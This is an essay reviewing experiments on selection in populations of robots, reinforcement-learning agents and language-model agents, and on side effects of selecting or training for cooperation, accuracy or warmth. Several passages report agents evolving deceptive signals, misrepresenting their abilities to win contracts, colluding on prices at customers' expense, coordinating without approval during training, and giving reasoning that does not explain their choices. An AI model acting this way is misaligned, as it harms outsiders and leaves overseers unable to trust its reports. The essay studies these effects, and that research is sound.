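Hamilton's rule predicts that altruism will spread when rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness between altruist and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the altruist. If helping costs 1 unit and gives the recipient 3, it should spread among clones (r = 1) but not among robots with a relatedness of 0.25, for which rb is only 0.75. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that the robots' altruism depended on relatedness, costs and benefits.

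Selection for foraging can make robots help unrelated partners less often than they would by chance. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes populations of 100 robots that foraged in pairs for 500 generations. The robots could not remember the past, so they could not return favours. Helping became common when each robot was paired with its clone. When partners were random, the robots became efficient foragers but helped less often than when they could not see each other. In all ten runs, avoiding others was therefore a side effect of selection for foraging.

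But relatedness does not guarantee cooperation. In a stag hunt, a player can catch a hare alone, but two players must work together to catch a more valuable stag. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* reports simulations that began with hare hunters and paired every agent with its clone. Cooperative hunting evolved in only four of 30 runs.

Signals also changed, although nobody scored them. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes an experiment by Floreano and colleagues, published in 2007, in which small colonies of robots looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. Food and poison looked the same from a distance, but the robots could emit light that others could see. The researchers varied how closely the robots in a colony were related, and whether they bred from the best individual robots or from the best colonies. Useful signals evolved readily when the robots in a colony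 were genetically similar or when the researchers bred from the best colonies. When they bred from the best individuals in colonies of unrelated robots, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies found less food.

In a 2009 follow-up, Mitri, Floreano and Keller found that competing robots evolved to hide information. At first the robots flashed at random, and successful robots gathered around the food, making that area bright. Others could follow the light, so selection favoured robots that emitted less light near food, although they never stopped completely. A developer who scores only how well each agent does its task could likewise make agents less honest or open without testing either trait.

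### Selecting for one measure of cognition

*Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2018) describes the closest counterpart to a breeder's selected line, though it does not involve cooperation. The experiments evolved agents whose "brains" were networks of logic gates, encoded in a string of bytes. The agents either caught small falling blocks while avoiding large ones, or produced sequences of zeros and ones that were as unpredictable as possible. Each experiment had 128 replicate populations of 100 agents and ran for 10,000 generations.

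In one experiment the researchers selected agents for a single measure of the brain at a time, instead of for their scores on these tasks, and recorded how the other measures changed. The measures included genome length, connection density, how much information the brain combined across its parts, and how much its internal state reflected the world beyond what its sensors currently detected.

Selection raised whichever measure the researchers chose. Selecting for measures that benefit from more connections also lengthened the genome, while selecting for sparse connections shortened it. Selecting for the ability to combine information also improved the ability to represent the world, at least somewhat, and vice versa. Only selection for combining information made the agents better at producing unpredictable sequences, and only very slightly.

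Two of the measures were how well an agent's sensor readings predicted its next sensor readings and how well they predicted its next action. In the sequence task, selecting for the action measure also raised the sensor measure, but selecting for the sensor measure did not raise the action measure. According to the formula for a correlated response, equally strict selection on either measure should change the other by the same number of standard deviations. But the formula assumes constant genetic correlations, which is unrealistic over 10,000 generations. Drift is unlikely to explain the asymmetry, because the result is an average over 128 populations.

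Some of the links between traits follow from the researchers' design. The genome lists each logic gate, so a brain with more gates needs a longer genome. Design also mattered in De Carlo and colleagues' robots, whose number of limbs changed faster under one genetic code than under another. These agents have no embryos or hormones, but the programmer creates new shared inherited causes by choosing how genes describe the agent.

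### Population-based training, step by step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Population-based training adds selection among many agents that are learning at the same time. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used it to train 32 agents at simulated two-a-side football. The procedure repeats five steps:

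1. **Play.** The program draws four agents at random for each match, and each agent learns from its own experience.
2. **Score.** Results update each agent's Elo rating, a number that predicts its chance of beating another agent.
3. **Replace.** The program compares an agent with another member of the population. If its expected win rate is below 47%, it loses its place.
4. **Copy.** A copy of the stronger agent's network fills that place, with some of the stronger agent's settings.
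5. **Alter.** The program randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, the weight on each kind of reward and how far ahead the agent values rewards.

The program then waits until the new agent has played enough matches before replacing or copying it. Because the copy includes the trained network, offspring inherit what their parent learned. Any change in a trait may therefore come from learning, selection or both. A neutral control would keep the learning and the random alterations but choose at random which agents to copy. Liu and colleagues instead compared their method with training that had no replacement or copying. This comparison shows that the whole procedure improved play, but not how much of the improvement came from selecting winners.

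The program chose which agents to copy by match results alone. Agents also received small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. At first they crowded around the ball. Later the weight on running towards it fell, teammates spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became much more common. In one test, an agent had the ball with two opponents in front of it and a free teammate to one side. Early in training, it completed 0 passes when the teammate was on one side and 31 when the teammate was on the other, while opponents intercepted 100 and 90. Late in training, it completed 76 and 56, and opponents intercepted 24 and 27. Teamwork thus followed from selection for winning, although it was not itself selected, and learning must have contributed much of it.

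The same procedure could give different results in a different population, because an agent's score depends on its opponents. Among three teams that Liu and colleagues used for evaluation, A usually won or drew against B, B against C, and C against A. Adding more teams like B would raise A's rating even if A did not change.

### Evolving a reward for helping others

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) came closest to selecting for cooperation. Its agents played two games in groups of five, drawn from a population of 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so players who pick too many can destroy the crop. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

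Each agent learned from the points it earned plus an internal reward. A small "reward network" calculated this internal reward from the recent earnings of all five players. The program tracked these earnings with a running total,

e(now) = 0.975 × e(previous step) + points earned now

so a point's influence halves about every 27 steps. If the reward network gives a positive value to other players' earnings, an agent can find it rewarding to clean up while others eat. Evolution adjusted the reward network, and the agent learned how to act on the resulting reward.

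Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing partners and of selecting reward networks.

| Arrangement | What selection scored | Points earned by the group |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Each agent's own points | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Own reward network, random partners | Each agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Own reward network, partners of similar cooperativeness | Each agent's own points | High in both games |
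| One reward network shared by the group, random partners | The group's points for the reward network, own points for the rest of the agent | High in both games |

When partners were random and selection scored only an agent's own points, the reward networks evolved to be mostly selfish. Matching cooperators with each other prevented this because their generosity then benefited other cooperators. The shared network also prevented it because the whole group's success determined which reward networks survived. Even with the shared network, agents were selected for group payoff rather than for generosity itself.

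In Harvest, agents with reward networks also spread their apple-picking over more of the game. Groups that shared a reward network based on past earnings divided the apples fairly evenly and rarely fined each other. Groups fined more if each agent had its own reward network, or if the shared network used expected rather than past earnings. Using expected earnings also made the players' actual earnings less equal. Selection for group payoff can therefore be compatible with very different amounts of punishment and inequality.

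The evolved reward networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, valuing other players' earnings was enough, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule that also discouraged overharvesting. A network that evolved in one game might therefore work badly in the other, but Wang and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Populations of altruists

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, assigned social preferences to agents instead of selecting for them. Each agent had a social value orientation, defined here as the angle

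θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

that it preferred. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants the others to have everything. During training, the agent lost some reward whenever the actual angle differed from its target. The experiment can therefore show what happens when every agent has a generous disposition, but not what selection would do to other traits.

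McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table shows the average total reward of a group and how equally the agents shared it, on a scale from 0 (one agent received everything) to 1 (equal shares).

| Population | Harvest: reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
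| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All equal-sharing (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Altruists earned much more reward as a group than selfish agents, but a few of them received most of it. Even when every agent wants the others to get the reward, some agents have to eat the apples. Most agents specialised in helping and a minority in collecting, and they kept these roles even when the group's membership changed. A developer who looked only at group reward would miss this specialisation.

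McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences make agents more adaptable. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations with that average might have done well because of the average rather than their diversity. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared, the mixed populations earned slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, and equality was no higher.

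In a mixed Harvest population, the more altruistic agents more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others. Both habits protected the crop. But an agent that never moved would also get a perfect score for leaving last apples, so selecting on that score alone could produce inactivity instead of restraint. Cleanup is a better test here because an agent has to work to contribute. In that game, the more altruistic agents removed more pollution.

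### Copying successful farmers

These experiments from 2018 to 2020 used small networks trained from scratch for one game, so their numbers are a poor guide to current AI. Some newer work still uses simulated worlds but examines more closely when cooperation lasts. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a world with a nutritious crop, a weed that crowds it out and a less nutritious wild plant. Agents could gather the wild plant or farm the crop by watering it, sowing seeds and removing weeds. Each agent learned only from its own reward.

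Groups of four agents learned to farm if wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards. In groups of more than about five, farming failed because some agents ate the crop without tending it. Hamon and colleagues then allowed an agent to leave a copy of itself when its total reward passed a threshold, and removed agents whose reward fell too low. With copying, farming survived in populations of up to 32, the maximum the program allowed.

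Hamon and colleagues conclude that copying protects a population from cheaters by spreading successful strategies. It is not obvious why it would, because the rule copied any agent with enough reward, and a cheater that eats a neighbour's crop may earn as much as the farmer or more. Perhaps inheritance mattered more than selection, because every copy of a farmer started with the skills its parent had taken many episodes to learn. They compared copying by reward with no copying. A control that copied agents at random, at the same rate, would separate the effect of selection from that of inheritance.

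Agents also moved around less once they farmed. This happened in groups of four without any copying, so learning caused it, not selection. A cooperative habit can also outlast the conditions that produced it. When wild plants became plentiful again, the agents kept farming, although agents that had never farmed would have gathered wild food under the same conditions.

### Exploiters and strangers

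A population can cooperate well internally and still be easy for an outsider to exploit. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained an agent for 25 million steps in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, then froze it and trained a new opponent specifically to beat it. In a game of laser tag, the new opponent needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat an agent that had practised only against itself. Practising against a population of 20 to 80 opponents made the agent harder to beat, and larger populations generally helped more.

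Czempin and Gleave suggest, but did not test, that agents trained in games with mutual gains may be easier to exploit because they may have learned to cooperate in ways that an opponent can abuse. This is plausible because defectors invaded McNally and colleagues' unconditional cooperators. However, an agent that also learned to stop cooperating with defectors might resist exploitation well.

Cooperation can also depend on recognising familiar partners. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) studied 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations where copies of successful players replaced others. Some strategies trained by evolution developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that identifies players of the same kind. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes. Such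 a player may cooperate perfectly with its own kind but defect against a cooperative stranger, so its record in its home population would overstate how well it cooperates with others.

Liu and colleagues found that football agents with memory did worse against outside teams than agents without it, perhaps because they had adapted too closely to the habits of their own population. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists cooperation with new partners as an unsolved problem. Agents have to cooperate with willing strangers, resist exploitation by others and adjust to unfamiliar conventions, so they need practice with a wide range of behaviour.

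Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that infers other players' motives from their behaviour, instead of relying on a fixed handshake, and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in evolutionary simulations that included this agent. Inferring motives could let it recognise a cooperative stranger that doesn't know a particular set of opening moves, but it would also give a deceptive player a reason to act as if it shared the agent's motives.

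### What the researchers selected and did not measure

| Study | What decided who left copies | How cooperation entered |
|---|---|---|
| McNally and colleagues | Points, minus a cost for network size | It could raise an agent's points |
| Waibel and colleagues | Success in collecting tokens | It could benefit relatives |
| Schossau and colleagues | One measure of the brain at a time | It played no part |
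| Liu and colleagues | Match results | It helped teams win |
| Wang and colleagues, shared reward network | Group points for reward networks, own points for the rest of the agent | Selection rewarded its results for the group |
| McKee and colleagues | Nothing, because there was no selection | Training rewarded a preferred division of rewards |
| Hamon and colleagues | Each agent's own total reward | Farming depended on enough agents tending the crop |

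None of these experiments selected individual agents for their readiness to accept a loss to help others. Wang and colleagues came closest by selecting reward networks for group payoff, but they did not introduce outside defectors or unfamiliar partners afterwards. McKee and colleagues varied which agents played together, but drew them all from the same population. The experiments did not select for docility either, because no agent in the table received instructions that it could follow or refuse.

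A direct test would start several selected lines and several control lines, whose agents are copied at random, from the same trained agents. The selection score would count only help that reduces the helper's own points, measured with varied partners in both observed and apparently unobserved rounds. Researchers would then place agents from every line with defectors, with cooperative strangers and in an unfamiliar game, and record how often they did nothing. If the selected lines lost more points to defectors than the controls did, researchers could add defectors to the selection test, which would show whether the weakness is part of cooperativeness or a result of never having met defectors.

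## Testing language-model populations and models trained to be agreeable

Unlike the small networks in the earlier simulations, a language model already has tendencies from its training, so a population of agents built on one model may lean towards generosity, wordiness or flattery before any selection begins.

### Selection in a simulated market

The arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues is the clearest controlled case. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off, and solved arithmetic problems such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. In two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other instead charged them one unit per token. The neutral control had no money and replaced two agents at random each round. There were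 ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Under these rules, agents broke even at 80% accuracy in the first market and 100 tokens per answer in the second. A typical founding agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market, so it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end of the experiment, agents in the first market were earning about 70 units a round on average. Agents in the second were still losing about 60, so selection for shorter answers had not finished.

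Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral control, where parents were random, which changes how to interpret these results. The rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but it may reflect the rewriting model's tendency to elaborate, since prompts that ask for more working produce more correct sums.

From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines and fell by 27 in the market with a token charge. Compared with the control's last round, accuracy was 27 points higher with the fines and 57 points lower with the token charge. Selection may therefore have changed accuracy more under the token charge, which ignored accuracy, than under the fines, which rewarded it. Agents in the market with fines also wrote more at the end than at the start, but not significantly more than agents in the control (p = 0.21).

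The correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and token use was almost as strong within the control (0.78), so selection did not create it. Because agents differed only in their inherited prompts, the correlation is probably close to the genetic correlation used in the correlated-response formula. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that models get more sums right when they write out the steps. The experiment therefore shows that selection can act through such a link, but not how often a developer would encounter an unexpected one.

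### When one founder's descendants take over

In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. On average, the largest family made up 93% of the final population, compared with 47% in the market with fines and 32% in the control. Faster turnover cannot explain the gap between the token market and the control, because both replaced about two agents a round. In the token market, only the five most profitable agents could become parents, so one thrifty family could supply nearly all the replacements.

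The 20 agents at the end of such a run are close relatives, so Pilgrim and colleagues compared the averages of whole runs.

A single run can't distinguish a side effect of selection from a quirk of the founding prompt that spread along with its brevity. Across ten runs with different founding prompts, a side effect should recur, while the quirks should differ. The fall in accuracy passes this test, since accuracy did not rise in any of the ten runs. The cause is also easy to see in the surviving prompts, one of which began "You are a silent calculator", while another included "Silence is mandatory".

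This experiment did not select for a social disposition, because the agents never met and could not help or harm one another. It is good evidence that selection on inherited prompts can change an unselected trait, but it does not show which traits would change if a developer selected for cooperativeness or docility.

### Cooperation over ten generations

In an earlier experiment that did involve cooperation, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. In each round, a donor chose how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. Donors could see what the partner had given in the previous round, and what the partner's earlier partner had given before that. No two agents met twice, so agents could benefit from generosity only through reputation. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six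 new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own, and the game began again.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models that were current in 2024. Every gift doubles in value, so wealth is a measure of cooperation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o it declined slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose and then collapsed in several runs. Small differences between founders may have mattered a lot. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, and 44% and 47% in the other two.

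It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New agents in the Claude populations were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A bias in how each model rewrites strategies could produce both trends, even if survival had nothing to do with generosity. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, but they did not run a control in which survivors were chosen at random. The market experiment suggests that such a bias can be large. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could have worked out a good strategy without any selection.

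The strategies also became more complicated, although nobody selected for complexity directly. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with a gift of 62%, then used a weighted average of three earlier gifts, and planned to give more in the last 14% of rounds. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so the last rule never applied and could persist without affecting the score, much like the comments in Hintze's self-copying programs.

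In a second version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and became poorer as a group. Claude agents did it in 0.06% of encounters, yet their average wealth rose. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause the rise, but the five runs varied widely, so it could also be due to chance.

### Newer models and fixed attitudes

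Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into code. It did this under three prompt styles, giving 12 combinations of model and style.

The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 agents. An agent's attitude determined which set of strategies it drew on. At each step the program copied one agent, favoring those with more points, and removed another at random, until all 12 had the same attitude. If points made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so the neutral baseline is one third when the population starts with four agents of each kind.

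From that equal start, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations, and aggression won less than a third of the time in all 12. When the program introduced errors by flipping 10% of moves at random, aggression won more often in every combination. With these errors and eight of the 12 agents starting out aggressive, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

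With the most direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other almost all the time but with its aggressive strategies only 3% of the time. The aggressive strategies therefore earned about 1 point a round, while cooperative pairs earned about 3. In this setting, selection favours cooperation together with quick retaliation, so a developer who kept the winning strategies would get both traits.

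When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones' average earnings rose from 61% to 91% of the cooperative ones'. The aggressive strategies then won 23% of the equal-start runs, up from 2%. Improving strategies in general can therefore remove much of the advantage that made cooperation spread.

Selection could change only the mix of attitudes in these populations, because the strategies never mutated. The differences between companies' models are hard to interpret, since each model coded its own strategies, some perhaps badly. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models produced worse outcomes for populations of hundreds of agents. The cooperative result may therefore depend on population size or on the method of selection.

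### Personalities as the inherited trait

Other researchers have given agents personalities instead of ready-made strategies. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023) studies how such traits evolve. When personalities are written descriptions, traits that weren't selected for can easily change too. A description such as "trusting and eager to please" covers both cooperativeness and docility, so copying it for one also spreads the other.

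In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with stable personality traits search for food in a grid world, reproduce, and leave texts that remain after they die. Cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government emerged, although nobody selected for them. Because later agents can read the texts, a norm can spread without any change in which personalities survive. A control with random births and deaths but the same access to texts would separate the effect of the texts from the effect of selection on personality.

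*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports no attacks in a run where agents competed for mates, compared with 76 in a run where they competed to survive. Selection for tameness is very unlikely to explain this difference, because only three offspring were born in the mate-competition run and most of its agents were founders. There are simpler explanations, since this was the only run with competition for mates, and it was also shorter and used a different map and a different set of possible actions.

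### Exploitation by less cooperative partners

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave agents built on a small Llama model (three billion parameters) personalities from the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types. Each type played every other type in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Types labelled "Feeling" cooperated 76% of the time and earned 41.2 points on average, while "Thinking" types cooperated 22% of the time and earned 45.5. The assigned personalities made a large difference to how the agents played, although models' self-descriptions can be a poor guide to their behaviour.

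This experiment did not involve selection, but its results suggest what selecting on different scores would do. A developer who copied the top earners from such a mixture would initially spread the less cooperative types. Copying the most cooperative agents would instead spread the Feeling types, which do well with each other but lose to a Thinking type from outside. GPT-5.4 Mini's reciprocating strategies do not have this weakness, so cooperative agents are not necessarily exploitable.

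An agent's neighbours also affect how much it cooperates. Qiu placed 50 agents in a network where a few had many more links than the rest. Changing the personalities of the best-connected tenth raised cooperation across the network from 28% to 67%. Selecting agents by their record in such a network therefore partly selects for their position in it.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Cooperation inside a group can also harm people outside it. Suppose two shops each buy an item for $6 and sell it to 50 customers. If competition keeps the price at $7, each shop makes $50. If both charge $10 and the customers still buy, each makes $200. The shops' extra $300 comes entirely from their customers. A test that scored only the shops' joint profit would count this as excellent cooperation.

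In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied simulated markets with two language-model sellers. Another language model repeatedly revised the strategic advice that both sellers shared. The sellers found stable ways to keep prices up without an explicit agreement, and coordinated much better than sellers without the revised advice. The advice also worked in markets not used in revising it.

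This was repeated revision of one shared text, not selection among many agents, so it doesn't show how often such selection would produce collusion. The shared text probably made coordination easier, because each seller was dealing with another that had read the same advice. Copying one successful prompt across a population would create the same situation. Vallinder and Hughes warned of this in 2024, and asked how developers could produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude.

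Competition can produce harmful behaviour even when it doesn't involve cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

### Why a model cooperates

An agent may be generous because it cares about another agent's success, because it expects a favour in return, or because the recipient is a copy that shares its goals. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, try to tell these motives apart by changing one condition at a time. For example, if an agent gives less when nobody will learn of its choice, part of its generosity came from concern for its reputation.

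One experiment placed three recent models in a simulated economy where each agent paid 10 credits a round for upkeep and shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The agents chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to themselves and to another agent. The prompts varied what the other agent was like and whether future partners would see the choice.

Claude Fable 5.1 weighted nearly every other agent's credits as heavily as its own, and whether its choices were public made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only when the prompt described the other agent as its continuation, as a "fork" of itself, or as sharing its goals. It gave more when its choices were public. GLM 5.3 also showed some general concern for others and sensitivity to reputation.

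GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if its "fork" would, although the prompts described the two in otherwise identical words. The models' written reasoning did not reliably explain these differences. In several comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices changed, but the summaries of its reasoning barely mentioned the likely motive.

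These motives affect whether a cooperative agent would join other agents in something their operators had not approved. Perrault and Wilder discuss recent security incidents in which OpenAI agents worked together during training runs, often in ways that made an individual agent less likely to complete its own task. They argue that public evidence cannot show whether the agents valued the group's success, had compatible goals, or simply found it easy to coordinate with near-copies of themselves.

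Their experiment offered no forbidden option, so it did not measure willingness to take part in unsanctioned actions. But the motives lead to different predictions. An agent that helps for its reputation has less reason to help in secret, while an agent that cares about another's success has a reason to help with or without approval, unless it cares more about staying within its instructions. So selecting for cooperativeness alone could also increase unsanctioned cooperation. A direct test would offer the same joint task with and without the operator's permission, and score refusal without permission as a separate trait.

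Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in framing can greatly affect how current models behave, so their results may not hold in other settings. They expect future models to have more stable dispositions.

### Models trained to be warm

Training a single model to be friendly can show whether friendliness and accuracy are connected inside the model, but not what selection would do.

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 of the replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. They report in their summary that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. On plain questions, errors rose by an average of 7.43 points, ranging from 4.9 on general trivia to 8.6 on medicine.

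The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The gap was largest where a kind reply is most likely to conflict with a correct one, which suggests that the training changed the models' priorities more than it reduced their knowledge.

Four further checks mostly support this reading:

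- Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm models wrote shorter replies, but after adjustment for length the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.
- Three of the models received the same training with coldly worded replies. The changes ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
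- Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) applied the cold-reply check to two models. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in about 90% of comparisons. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added GPT-4o to the check, and the share fell to 79%. The average increase in errors from warmth training was 7.43 points in both versions.

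### A challenge to the warmth result

Cold replies are also more direct and concise than warm ones, which could help accuracy. A more neutral comparison would be a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using about ten times as many conversations from the same public source.

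The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that both teams used. Each cell gives the model's scores before training, after training on the original replies, and after training on warm replies.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
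| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Across these nine comparisons, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on warm ones. Warmth therefore explains none of the average loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests. Models trained on warm replies scored slightly lower than those trained on the originals in some cases, such as trivia for Llama and Qwen, but with 500 questions, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

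This objection is serious but does not refute the original claim. All three models have about eight billion parameters or fewer, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their smallest model lost some general ability. Their cold-reply check covered only larger models, where the training process itself did little harm. Neither team trained a large model on the original replies, which is the experiment most likely to settle the question.

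The rebuttal also provides little evidence on whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before any warmth training, so warmth could hardly have made them worse.

Their second experiment found a possible drawback. They built a smaller set of training examples that matched the subjects of the tests. One version was warm throughout, and the other used a firm, direct, professional or warm tone depending on the subject. Accuracy then fell much less. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the warm version lowered scores by 9 to 23 points. The mixed-tone version lowered them by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised them by 20 in the third. In the first experiment, warm training had given better scores on this test than training on the original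 replies, so the drawback may depend on the rest of the training data.

### A shared direction for warmth and compliance

If warmth does make models more agreeable in harmful ways, the two traits might share an internal cause. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats warmth and compliance with unsafe requests as two directions in a model's internal activity. If the angle between them is θ, moving the model one unit towards warmth also moves it cos θ units towards compliance, which is half a unit at 60° and zero at 90°. Cos θ plays much the same role as a genetic correlation in breeding.

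Before any fine-tuning, cos θ was high in Llama-3.1-8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models. A shared direction could therefore explain a strong side effect in Llama better than in the others. The evidence for the side effect is also mixed. Warmth training reduced safety in this study but left refusals of harmful requests unchanged in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Models trained to win approval

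In warmth training, a model learns to imitate a style that the developer has chosen. A developer can instead reward whatever an audience likes, so that the traits that spread depend on the audience's tastes. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to win audience approval in a competitive setting and found that harmful behaviour also increased.

The people judging a model may be rewarding some of the unwanted behaviour directly. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which people preferred flattering models to blunter ones, even when the flatterers gave bad advice. In that case flattery is part of what earns approval, so a developer would be wrong to call it a side effect. A correlated response would be a change that the judges neither noticed nor liked, such as poorer arithmetic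 on questions that no user had asked. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could hide the trait from the judges, for example by having fact-checkers remove false statements from replies before the judges rate them. If false statements still became more common in the uncorrected replies, the judges' approval of them could not be the reason.

The same preference would matter if a company released several finished models and kept the one users rated highest. That would be selection in the strict sense, because the company would be choosing among whole models. None of the training studies tested this.

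### What each design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on prompts with a random-parent control (Pilgrim and colleagues) | That selection caused a change in an unselected trait | Whether selecting for a social disposition would do the same |
| Selection on strategies without such a control (Vallinder and Hughes) | That cooperation rose or fell over generations | Whether selection or biased rewriting was responsible |
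| Competition among fixed strategies (Zúñiga Bolívar) | Which attitude wins more often than chance predicts | What would happen if strategies could mutate |
| Assigned personalities (Qiu) | How cooperative agents fare against others | What selection would change |
| Revision of shared advice (Tian) | That optimising advice can lead to collusion | How often selection in a population would do so |
| Choices under altered conditions (Perrault and Wilder) | Which motives best explain a model's cooperation | Whether those motives are stable or inherited |
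| Fine-tuning with a tone control (Ibrahim and colleagues; Shi and colleagues) | Whether training for a friendly tone lowers accuracy | Whether choosing the friendliest of several models would too |

No study in the table selects language-model agents for a social disposition and compares them with a neutral control. Experimenters could adapt the donor game to do this at little cost. They would choose survivors by how much each agent gave, choose survivors at random in a second set of populations, and give new agents the same instructions in both sets. They could then test both sets for accuracy, collusion and resistance to exploitation. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 for each run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so five control runs would have cost them about $51.

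## Limiting the changes nobody wanted

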